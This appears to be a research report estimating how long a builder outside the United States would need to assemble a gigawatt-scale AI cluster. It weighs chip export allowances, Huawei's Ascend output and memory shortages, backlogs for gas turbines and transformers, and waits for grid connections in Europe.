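Before BIS published these conditions, McGuire considered a case in which China received three million H200s in 2026, with 750,000 going to each of four companies. Under the cap, that would require six million H200s in the United States, more than all the AI chips Nvidia made in 2025.

### How long G42's allowance would have taken to fill a gigawatt

Before the July exemption, the usual estimate of G42's chip supply was 100,000 a year. Epoch AI still cites reports of that figure for Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, but leaves open whether it applied to G42, Oracle or both. The time needed to fill a site at a fixed rate is:

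years = IT power ÷ (IT power per chip × chips per year)

At 2 kW per chip, 1 GW of IT power can run 500,000 chips (1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW). At 100,000 chips a year, delivery would take five years.

The figure of 2 kW per chip is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100 equivalents at 200 MW for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the buildings would hold around 100,000 chips at 2 kW each.

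Chips that use more power fill the site sooner, because fewer of them fit. The site would also fill sooner if American partners imported chips under their own allowance. In the table, the 200,000 column assumes one partner with an allowance equal to G42's, and the 500,000 column assumes that partners together import 400,000 chips a year.

| IT power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | Years at 100,000 a year | Years at 200,000 a year | Years at 500,000 a year |
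|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | 500,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 kW | 333,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 kW | 250,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The partners' chips would fill the halls, but G42 would not have a cluster of its own. If Oracle owned four-fifths of the chips and OpenAI used them, the site could reach a gigawatt in a year while G42 owned only 100,000 chips.

Computing performance is a better measure than power of when G42 would reach frontier scale. Reaching one million H100e would take 400,000 GB300s, or four years at 100,000 chips a year. With chips that match the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 output, about 3.9 H100e each, it would take about 256,000 chips, or 2.6 years at the same rate. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes less restrictive with each new generation, as long as the buyer is allowed to choose the newest.

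Epoch AI expects the Abu Dhabi site to reach 1 GW around January 2028. If the only supply from November 2025 had been 100,000 chips a year, about 217,000 would have arrived by then, enough for 433 MW at 2 kW per chip. Since July 2026, Nvidia's production and G42's money have limited G42's imports. With 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output, G42 could get 500,000 chips within about 20 months of the first delivery.

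### How many chips Huawei can make

Most of Huawei's 2026 production depends on memory that it cannot keep buying, or on memory that is too slow for its best chips. Epoch AI estimates the year's output of Ascend chips at 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025:

- 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory than HBM. Huawei designed them for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt.
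- 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign HBM, either from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 are 950DTs, the version with faster memory, using Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Without the 950PRs, the total is about 490,000 H100e, half of a frontier-scale cluster. Even with the 950PRs included, a builder that received half of Huawei's output would need more than two years to collect one million H100e.

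Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect, but that stockpile is nearly gone, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei's chip production will depend on smuggled HBM and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT is expanding quickly, from an estimated 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but other Chinese chip designers also want its memory.

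| Year | Memory assumed | Huawei output (H100e) | Nvidia output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 23 million |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM, optimistic growth | 12–18 million | No estimate |

The smuggling estimates are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

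Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire's main case for 2025 was 400,000 chips, but Epoch AI now estimates 800,000, which matches McGuire's aggressive case. Much of the difference came from foreign parts, however. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei can no longer buy legally. Even McGuire's aggressive case for 2026 puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing output, close to Epoch AI's figure.

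Each Huawei chip is also weaker. The 950DT has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's dies, cannot get the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

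Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. For 2031, Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a process at least two generations ahead of SMIC's. However, stacked layers are harder to cool, and one defective layer can ruin the stack. Nvidia plans to stack denser layers in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

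US rules make it legally risky to use Ascend chips anywhere in the world, which gives a builder outside China a further reason to avoid them (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). A country that could not get a licence for Nvidia's chips would have to accept that risk and persuade Huawei to export chips that Chinese companies also want.

### Whether more chips can make up for weaker ones

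Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and a system of up to 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. But data between distant chips in the larger system has to cross shared links, which may be congested, whereas all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once.

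Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has provided the best evidence that large groups of Chinese chips can train a big model. It says that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 35 trillion tokens. By the standard approximation, the number of operations is:

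6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25

If the chips were similar to Huawei's older 910B and ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, the job would take about 33 days, including an allowance for failures and restarts. The claim is therefore credible, though Meituan has not published the actual duration or efficiency. The model performs well below the leading ones.

A strong model may also need less computing power than a frontier-scale cluster provides. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, activates only a small part of its network for each token. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s would take five. The whole project, including experiments and later training, would take 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs for much of a year. At half an H100e each, those chips amount to no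 more than 5% of a frontier-scale cluster. Chinese companies can therefore train strong models on Chinese chips long before they can build a cluster like Colossus 2 from them.

Software makes Huawei's Ascend chips harder to use. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation in CANN. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan says that its own run finished without returning to an earlier checkpoint, so these problems can be overcome. Adding chips from other Chinese makers would be harder, because they use different software and networks. There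 is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands.

The number of chips is a more serious obstacle. A GB300 delivers three to five times as much inference as an Ascend chip, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it does eight to ten times as much work in large training runs, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster. At that ratio, matching the 400,000 GB300s in a cluster of one million H100e would take 3.2 to 4 million Ascend chips, two to three times Huawei's output in 2026. The ratio comes from a model, and better software could lower it. Even going by peak performance alone, the cluster would need about two million Ascend 950DTs.

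Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the processor in a GB300. At those prices, the Nvidia chips would cost $16 billion, and enough 950DTs to match them in training would cost $64 billion to $80 billion. A government might pay that much for independence from the United States, but the memory shortage would remain.

Finally, a cluster of Chinese chips would need more **power**. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend 910Cs use about 23 MW, or 1.4 kW each. At that rate, 3.2 to 4 million chips would need 4.6 to 5.8 GW, compared with 0.8 GW for the GB300s. The newer 950DT is more efficient, at least in inference, so a cluster of those should need less. The computing capacity per megawatt at Huawei's Horinger campus implies a lower figure, about 2.1 GW for one million H100e on paper. McGuire says China equals or surpasses the United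 States in electricity generation, so a Chinese builder may be able to supply that much. Elsewhere, a builder who used Chinese chips to avoid waiting for a licence could wait longer for power.

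## Waiting for gas turbines and transformers

A builder that orders a large gas turbine in December 2026 will probably receive it in 2030 or later, well after its chips and data halls could be ready. Small turbines take 18 to 36 months. Builders usually choose gas for on-site generation because a gas plant runs day and night and needs little land, but turbine factories cannot keep up with current demand. Large transformers can take about as long, and builders that rely on the public grid need those too.

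### Large turbines, small turbines and engines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The biggest models, called heavy-duty or large-frame turbines, produce hundreds of megawatts each. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, counted 846 gas turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, with a total capacity of 100.3 GW. The most advanced large models, the H and J classes, made up 14% of the units but more than half of the capacity, which works out to an average of at least 420 MW each.

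Power companies often add a boiler that uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for another turbine. This combined-cycle plant converts about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with roughly 40% for a gas turbine alone, but it takes longer to build. A developer that needs power sooner can start with the gas turbines and add the steam equipment later.

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators, and they typically produce 30 to 60 MW each. Small industrial turbines have a similar range. Piston engines, which resemble ship engines, produce up to about 20 MW each. A gigawatt site would need dozens of them, but it would lose little power when one stopped.

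GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan make most of the large gas turbines. The blades are the main obstacle for newcomers. The gas reaching the first row of blades is hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal with fine channels for cooling air and coat it with ceramic. Mark Nelson, an energy consultant, told Fortune that "only a few companies on Earth" could make the most efficient turbines. Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could harm quality and shorten the life of parts.

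Manufacturers also remember years of weak sales. In the decade before Covid, the world bought about 30 GW of gas-fired capacity a year, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova is expanding mostly by installing about 400 new machines in its existing factories. Its plan to make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030 depends on future orders, in the view of a BNP Paribas analyst cited in Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

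### What the backlogs and quoted waits measure

GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract at the end of September 2026, up from 116 GW three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2026). It expects at least 130 GW by year-end. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW at the end of June, according to Utility Dive. Jaffe gives two different figures for Mitsubishi, 32 GW and 35 GW.

GE Vernova's total looks much larger partly because it includes slot reservations, which are paid claims on a place in future production. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) divides the June figure into 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. Siemens Energy's 69 GW appears to cover only firm orders, since it equals the previous quarter's 60 GW of orders plus 15 GW booked minus 6 GW shipped. If so, Siemens Energy had more firm orders than GE Vernova. It expected orders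 and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

Dividing a manufacturer's backlog by its annual output gives a rough waiting time. GE Vernova (2026) planned to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will build about 108 GW from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and finish the 122 GW around the middle of 2031. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, so it must speed up considerably to meet that schedule. Siemens Energy's 69 GW would take about four and a half years to build at the 15 to 16 GW it could deliver this year.

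Manufacturers and analysts quote waits ranging from 18 months for small gas turbines to more than five years for large ones. Their figures also measure different things.

| Who gave the figure | Wait or date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, June 2026 | Booked out until fiscal 2028 | Production places already taken |
| Siemens Energy, August 2026 | Three years or more | Lead times across the company |
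| Press report on Siemens Energy, November 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | Delivery of a turbine ordered now |
| GE Vernova, July 2026 | 2031 | Delivery year for new reservations |
| Mitsubishi Power, June 2026 | Five years or more; 2031–34 | Lead time for new installations; delivery years in new contracts |
| Noble, large turbines | More than five years | Order to delivery |
| Noble, small turbines | 18–36 months | Order to delivery |
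| Noble, average turbine | 2031 | First operation |

Siemens Energy's three-year figure is the least useful for planning a large plant because it covers all the company's products. The November report from the newspaper *Börsen-Zeitung*, cited by Jendrischik (2026) in *Siemens und Siemens Energy*, implies a wait of three to five years, which is closer to what a new customer would face. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that in July GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 and had more than half of that year's production under contract.

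Installation also adds months between a turbine's delivery and first power. A crew has to set it on its foundation, connect the gas and electrical equipment, and test it. The crew can do most of the groundwork while the factory builds the turbine.

The queue for gas turbines is growing. Jendrischik cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the industry can make 60 to 70 GW a year but has orders of about 110 GW. If those are yearly orders and production stays at 65 GW, each year adds about eight months of work to the queue. A builder that puts off its order for a year could therefore receive its turbines 20 months later. New factory capacity will shorten that extra delay, but Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

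#### Demand from the Iran war

The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 brought forward some orders from the Gulf. Javier Cavada, who heads Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told S&P Global that Gulf governments moved quickly to show investors that their power supply was reliable. They were contracting plants for delivery after 2030. Saudi Arabia had ordered more turbines than any country except the United States, though much of that demand came from replacing oil-fired plants and supporting new industry.

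No manufacturer has published a figure for the war's effect alone. In late June, four months after the war began, Siemens Energy raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW. It gave data centers as the main reason, so the war's share of the 20 GW increase is probably small. The new Gulf plants are due after 2030, so their turbine orders compete directly with those a builder places now and should not delay turbines that earlier customers have secured.

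### Slot reservations and earlier places

A customer pays to reserve a slot before settling the plant's details, and signs a firm order later. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average. GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations in the second quarter of 2026. Reserving early is a cheap way for a non-US builder to shorten the lead time, because it can join the queue while it is still looking for a site and applying for permits. The builder loses money if the project fails.

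Manufacturers do not publish who holds each place in their order queues. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova has about 100 gas equipment customers in 25 countries, 20% of them data center operators. The industry's share of orders is higher than that if those operators place larger orders than other customers or buy through power companies. A Siemens Energy sales executive said in spring 2026 that data center developers placed most new turbine orders, according to Jendrischik.

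A late buyer can try to move up the queue by paying more. Siemens Energy says customers are doing this because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". But more money cannot quickly increase production, and Christian Bruch, the company's chief executive, said in June that it had already done everything it could. Paying more helps most when another customer drops out or a factory expansion opens new production slots. Siemens Energy plans to add capacity for 15 more large turbines in 2027 and 20 more medium-sized ones by 2028, but customers have already taken some of those slots.

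Taking over a stalled project may work better. Noble says companies buy some turbines for contingency planning, so not every unit on order has a plant waiting for it. A power company that loses its financing or permits may be glad to sell its place in the queue, although the manufacturer usually has to agree. Used turbines from closed power stations are another possibility, but they need inspection and often new blades, which come from the same busy casting plants.

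Electrical frequency limits which large turbines a buyer can use. The United States, Saudi Arabia and South Korea use 60 hertz, so their large turbines turn 3,600 times a minute. Europe, the UAE and China use 50 hertz, so they need different models that turn 3,000 times a minute. A French company therefore cannot simply take over an American plant's large turbine. Many small turbines drive their generators through a gearbox, so suppliers can adapt them more easily to either frequency.

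### The size and price of a gigawatt plant

A site with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.3 GW in total if facility power is 1.3 times IT power. Three 450 MW turbines would supply this with 50 MW to spare, but the site would lose a third of its power whenever one stopped. Adding one spare turbine brings the plant's capacity to 1.8 GW. With 28.3 MW turbines, the site needs 46 in operation, and adding five spares would bring capacity to only about 1.44 GW, so small turbines need less spare capacity.

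The plant with large turbines would take 9% of GE Vernova's planned yearly output of 20 GW, or about 33 days of production, and about 12% of what Siemens Energy can deliver this year. Either manufacturer could easily supply a single plant of this size, so a builder waits mainly because other customers are ahead of it.

Warm air is thinner, so a gas turbine may lose 10% to 20% of its output on a 45°C day unless the operator cools the incoming air. A plant in the Gulf therefore needs extra turbines or cooling equipment for summer afternoons, when the data center's own cooling also uses the most power.

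Noble reports that average gas turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, a 1.8 GW power plant costs $5.4 billion. The 500,000 GB300 chips in a gigawatt site would cost about $20 billion. If those chips lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $330 million a month. A builder whose chips are already waiting could pay a 20% premium on the plant, or $1.1 billion, and recover it if the plant started a little over three months sooner. Electricity companies seldom gain that much from speed, which helps explain why data centers can outbid them.

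Getting enough gas can be a bigger obstacle than paying for it. At 40% efficiency, generating 1.3 GW continuously takes about 7 million cubic metres of gas a day, so the site has to be near a major pipeline with spare capacity. Gas is cheap in the Gulf, but much of Europe imports it. In July 2026, S&P Global put the price of power from a 50% efficient German gas plant at €7.20 per megawatt-hour less than the cost of its fuel and carbon permits. At that margin, generating 1.3 GW all year would cost about €82 million more than buying the power on the wholesale market. A frontier-scale builder could afford that, but would also have to pay for the plant.

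### Faster substitutes

| Option | Delivery | Equipment for 1.3 GW, without spares | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small turbines | 18–36 months | 26 at 50 MW or 46 at 28.3 MW | Gas |
| Mobile turbines | Weeks if a rental company has them; otherwise as for small turbines | About 50 at 26 MW | Gas, sometimes diesel |
| Piston engines | Roughly one to two years in 2025 | 65–130 at 10–20 MW | Gas, sometimes diesel |
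| Fuel cells | Months for small orders | Thousands of modules | Gas |
| Solar with batteries | Two years or more | About 6.8 GW of panels and 25 GWh of batteries | None |
| Chinese-made turbines | Little public evidence at this scale outside China | 26 at 50 MW | Gas |

Small turbines are the most dependable of these. A builder that orders them in December 2026 should receive them between June 2028 and December 2029. They have become popular, and 70% of the turbines ordered worldwide in 2025 were below 100 MW. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes an order for ten 28.3 MW turbines, with first deliveries in 2027, to supply up to 250 MW to American data centers. A gigawatt site would need an order five times as large. Small turbines burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same output, but this matters less to a builder that plans to connect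 to the grid later and keep them as backup.

Mobile turbines, which xAI used in Memphis, are now hard to rent. Solaris, SpaceX's main rental supplier, has a total order book of about 1.7 GW, only a little more than a single 1 GW site would need. A non-US builder could perhaps rent enough for a first hall of 100 or 200 MW while it waits for permanent turbines.

Piston engines come from a wider range of manufacturers than large turbines, including shipbuilding suppliers in Europe and Asia. They keep most of their efficiency when they run below full power, and they lose less output than turbines in hot weather. Their main drawback is upkeep, since a site with 100 large engines has well over a thousand cylinders to maintain. The site also needs space, noise barriers and exhaust treatment.

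Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they usually cause less local air pollution, which can make permits easier to get. They are built in factories as small modules, which a builder can add one data hall at a time. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer, said in 2025 that it would be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. A 1.3 GW order would take 65% of that annual output, so a new customer could not expect the whole plant within months. Fuel cells have generally cost more than turbines, though rising turbine prices have narrowed the gap.

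**Solar panels and batteries** avoid the turbine queue, and builders can install them in stages. In 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, announced a project with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, designed to supply 1 GW around the clock. It put the cost at about $6 billion and planned to finish in 2027. A 1.3 GW version would need 6.8 GW of panels, about 25 GWh of batteries and nearly $8 billion. It would cost more to build than the gas plant but would need no fuel.

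The design suits a desert with year-round sun and plenty of empty land. In northern Europe, panels produce only a small fraction of their summer output in December, and batteries cannot store months of electricity at a reasonable price. A builder there would still need gas or a grid connection for the winter. In the Gulf, a builder could also combine solar with a smaller number of turbines, which would run at night and replace most of the batteries.

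Chinese manufacturers make small and medium turbines, including a 50 MW model from Dongfang Electric, and build some larger ones with foreign technology. They could deliver sooner to a builder in China, but China is the third-largest centre of turbine demand, according to Cavada, so they already have many domestic customers. Outside China, lenders and insurers may want turbines with a longer operating record, and the owner would depend on Chinese engineers for blades and repairs.

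South Korea's Doosan Enerbility may be a better alternative for a large plant. In October 2025 it agreed to supply two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company by the end of 2026, a wait of about 14 months. ServerNews has since reported that Doosan overtook Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, which is likely to lengthen its queue. The model Doosan sold is designed for 60 hertz grids, so it suits Saudi Arabia but not France or the UAE.

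### Transformers and switchgear

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power lines use high voltage because the same power then needs less current, and less current means less energy lost as heat. For the three-phase supply that large sites use:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

The site takes its supply at high voltage to limit energy losses in the line. Delivering 1.3 GW requires about 1,900 amps at 400 kilovolts (kV). At 33 kV it would require about 22,700 amps, and a line with the same resistance would lose nearly 150 times as much energy. Large transformers at the site lower the voltage for distribution between the halls. The site would need five transformers rated at 300 megavolt-amperes (a measure close to megawatts), plus at least one spare.

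Switchgear consists of the breakers and switches that connect and disconnect circuits. When a fault occurs, a breaker has a fraction of a second to stop a current many times higher than normal before the current destroys the transformer. Where land is scarce, builders use gas-insulated switchgear, which encloses the live parts in metal and takes up much less room.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order because the voltages, cooling, noise limits and response to faults depend on the site and the local network. The delivery route also matters, since a unit weighing hundreds of tonnes has to fit under bridges. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, dry the insulation for days and test each unit at high voltage. Transformers also need special steel and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry conductors through the metal tank.

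Bushings are scarce enough that GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, one of its suppliers. Some of Trench's existing contracts run into the next decade. The purchase should close in late 2027, too late to help a builder ordering now.

#### How long they take

Siemens Energy put its lead time for large transformers at around five years in late 2025, according to Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary*. Its grid division then had a backlog of €42 billion. The backlog had grown to €51 billion by June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog, Joining GE Vernova and Baker Hughes* (2026). New orders that quarter were 1.48 times revenue, which implies quarterly revenue of about €3.6 billion. At that rate, the backlog would take about three and a half years to fill. This is only a rough check because the division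 also sells other equipment, but it doesn't suggest that the wait has shortened. The company plans to expand its transformer and switchgear capacity by about 50% by 2030.

Other estimates are lower. Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait in 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid, or about two and a half to three years. The International Energy Agency estimated waits of up to four years worldwide for large units. Averages include smaller and simpler transformers, so a European builder that needs several 400 kV units should plan for three to five years unless a manufacturer commits to an earlier date.

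Buyers in the Gulf import much of their largest equipment. They face similar waits from European suppliers but have more choice because they also buy from Asia. Waits in China are much shorter, generally about a year or less according to trade reports, because the country has the world's largest transformer industry and makes most of the materials itself. Switchgear usually arrives sooner than the largest transformers, but high-voltage models can still take two years or more.

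On-site generation can avoid some of this wait. Small turbines and engines typically produce power at 11 to 15 kV, so a builder can divide the site into blocks and supply the halls in each one from nearby generators at medium voltage. The site still needs many smaller transformers, but more factories make those and the designs are more standard. A builder with small turbines could start before its 400 kV transformers arrived and add the grid connection later. The high-voltage equipment is much harder to avoid with large turbines.

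Solid-state transformers, which use electronics to change voltage, may eventually simplify the equipment inside a site. GE Vernova has received an order for one 6 MW unit. Supplying 1.3 GW would take about 217 of these units, and they would not replace the large transformers at the grid connection.

#### Chinese and Korean suppliers

South Korean transformer manufacturers such as HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung Heavy Industries sell to buyers in Europe, the Gulf and the United States. American demand has filled their order books several years ahead, so buying from them saves only a little time, if any.

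Chinese manufacturers probably deliver sooner. American tariffs and security concerns keep many of their products out of the United States, which leaves more capacity for other buyers. Most non-US builders can legally buy from them, and Gulf utilities already do. In Europe, some network operators are reluctant to use Chinese control equipment because they fear remote interference. A builder can reduce that concern by buying the transformer from China and its electronic controls elsewhere.

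The builder chooses only the equipment on its own side of the grid connection. The network operator chooses the rest, usually from suppliers whose products it has already tested. Approving a new supplier can take many months. If the builder buys a Chinese transformer that arrives in a year, it may therefore go unused until the operator's transformers and breakers are in place.

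## Connecting a gigawatt site to the grid

A builder that wants a gigawatt from the public grid in western Europe should plan to wait six to ten years, longer than for chips, buildings or even large gas turbines. Amazon builds a data center in about two years but can wait up to seven for a European grid connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays*. Governments spent much of 2025 and 2026 changing the rules for who connects first. New rules can shorten the paperwork, but a site this large may also need new power lines.

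### From application to first supply

A gigawatt site connects to the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power across a country. The steps are similar everywhere.

| Step | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Administrative | The builder states the location, capacity and start date, and often has to show that it controls the land |
| Network study | Administrative | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and list the reinforcements it needs |
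| Offer and agreement | Administrative | The operator proposes a connection point, cost and date, and the builder pays a deposit |
| Permits | Administrative | Authorities review the routes of new lines, and landowners and residents can object |
| Lines and substation | Physical | Crews put up towers, string wires and install transformers and switchgear |
| First supply | Physical | The operator tests the protection equipment and switches the site on, usually in stages |

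In the first round of Germany's application procedure, which opened in April 2026, grid operators made connection offers on 1 December, eight months later. Each applicant pays €50,000 and the grid operators then score the project, according to *Powering the AI boom* (2026), a guide to the procedure by the law firm Freshfields. Successful applicants get a binding offer, which they accept by paying a deposit of €1,500 per megawatt, or about €2 million for a site that draws 1.3 GW. The connection agreement usually sets a start-up date, and the operator can withdraw the connection if the builder is at fault for missing it.

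The International Energy Agency estimates in *Electricity 2026* (2026) that planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data center.

### Why one site can need new lines

Operators run transmission grids so that the failure of any one line or transformer does not overload the rest. Suppose two circuits supply a region and each can carry 2 GW. The operator can promise only 2 GW in total, because either circuit must be able to carry the whole load if the other fails. If the region already uses 1.2 GW at its peak, a new site drawing 1.3 GW would raise peak demand to 2.5 GW. The region would then be 0.5 GW short after a fault, even though the two circuits can carry 4 GW when both are working.

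A single 1.3 GW site puts all of its demand on the few circuits nearby. Lines further away may overload too, because the extra power has to travel from generators elsewhere on the grid. A hundred 13 MW sites spread over a wide area would add the same demand but use spare capacity on many different lines.

Building a new line is the slowest remedy. The IEA compares it with several ways to get more out of existing lines:

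| Upgrade | How it works | Extra capacity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Sensors let a line carry more when wind or cold air cools it | 20–30% | 1–2 years |
| Power-flow control | Equipment steers current towards lines with room to spare | 10–20% | 2–3 years |
| Reconductoring | Crews hang better wires on existing towers | 50–100% | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | The operator converts a line to a higher voltage | 100–200% | 4–7 years |
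| New high-voltage line | Crews build a new route | Depends on the line | 7 years or more |

In the example, each of the two circuits needs 25% more capacity. Dynamic line rating might provide it on a cold, windy day but not on a hot, still one, so the operator could not guarantee the supply all year. Reconductoring would provide enough capacity and could save three years or more compared with building a new line. It works only if the towers can support the new wires and the operator can switch off one circuit at a time while crews replace the old ones.

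### One gigawatt compared with whole countries

A strong local transmission line does not help if the country lacks enough power to supply the site. The table compares national power systems against a steady load of 1 GW and against the 1.3 GW that a site with 1 GW of IT power would typically need.

| Country | Size of system (GW) | Measure | Share taken by 1 GW | Share taken by 1.3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
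| Ireland | About 6 | Peak demand | 17% | 22% |
| Denmark | 7 | Peak demand | 14% | 19% |
| UAE | About 20 | Current demand | 5% | 7% |
| Norway | About 25 | Peak demand | 4% | 5% |
| Poland | 30 | Peak demand | 3% | 4% |
| Britain | 45 | Peak demand | 2% | 3% |
| France | 60 | Average generation | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Japan | 120 | Average generation | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| United States | 600 | Average generation | 0.2% | 0.2% |
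| China | 1,200 | Average generation | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The averages come from Epoch AI, which calculated what share of each country's generation 30 GW of data centers would use. A site looks slightly larger relative to average output than to peak output, because the average is lower. The UAE figure is an inference from *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), which equates the planned AI campus's full 5 GW with a quarter of the country's current demand.

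One cluster would strain the whole system in Ireland or Denmark. Data centers already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and one frontier-scale site would roughly double their consumption. The grid operator would also have to prepare for a fault at the site. If 1.3 GW of demand disappeared within a second, power stations would have to cut their output just as fast to keep the grid's frequency stable.

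Britain, France and Japan could each supply one gigawatt site, but supplying several would be harder. SolarQuarter's *IEA warns Europe must upgrade energy systems* (2025) reports that new data centers could reach 10% of peak demand in Spain and the Netherlands and 4–5% in Germany and France. In China and the United States, one site would use a tiny share of national demand, so the difficulty is delivering that much power to one place.

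### Current waits in Europe

The longest waits are in cities where data centers already cluster. In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, new facilities wait an average of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, and up to 13 in the most congested areas (Euronews, 2026). *How data centre flexibility can help solve Europe’s grid bottleneck* (Agora Energiewende, 2026) also gives 7 to 10 years as the upper end for Europe. *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* (Hale, 2026) gives a lower figure of six years.

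National figures vary in age and quality. BCG's *Mind the Queue* cites a wait of up to ten years for Dutch data centers and an industry association's average of up to seven years for German ones. It also quotes a 2023 statement by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, that projects faced an average delay of more than five years, a figure that covers power stations as well as data centers.

Waits for a grid connection also vary within countries. Businesses in the Rhineland coal region wait up to 15 years (Jendrischik, 2026, *Rheinisches Revier*). In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, a connection takes up to nine years, longer than getting permits and building the data center (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*).

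In Ireland, the grid operator EirGrid indicated in 2022 that it was unlikely to connect more data centers around Dublin before 2028. Newer rules allow connections, but a new site must have generators or batteries on site or nearby and get at least 80% of its yearly electricity from newly built Irish renewables, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine.

Queue sizes are easier to find than waiting times for the Nordic countries. *A quick guide on how to manage data center grid connection queues*, a Substack post by paczyzak, puts Denmark's queue at about 60 GW, almost nine times the country's peak demand. The Danish operator, Energinet, responded by temporarily pausing connections, so a builder there cannot count on any connection date. Finland's queue is about 50 GW, more than three times its peak demand. Norway and Sweden have no single national waiting time because spare capacity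 differs so much between regions.

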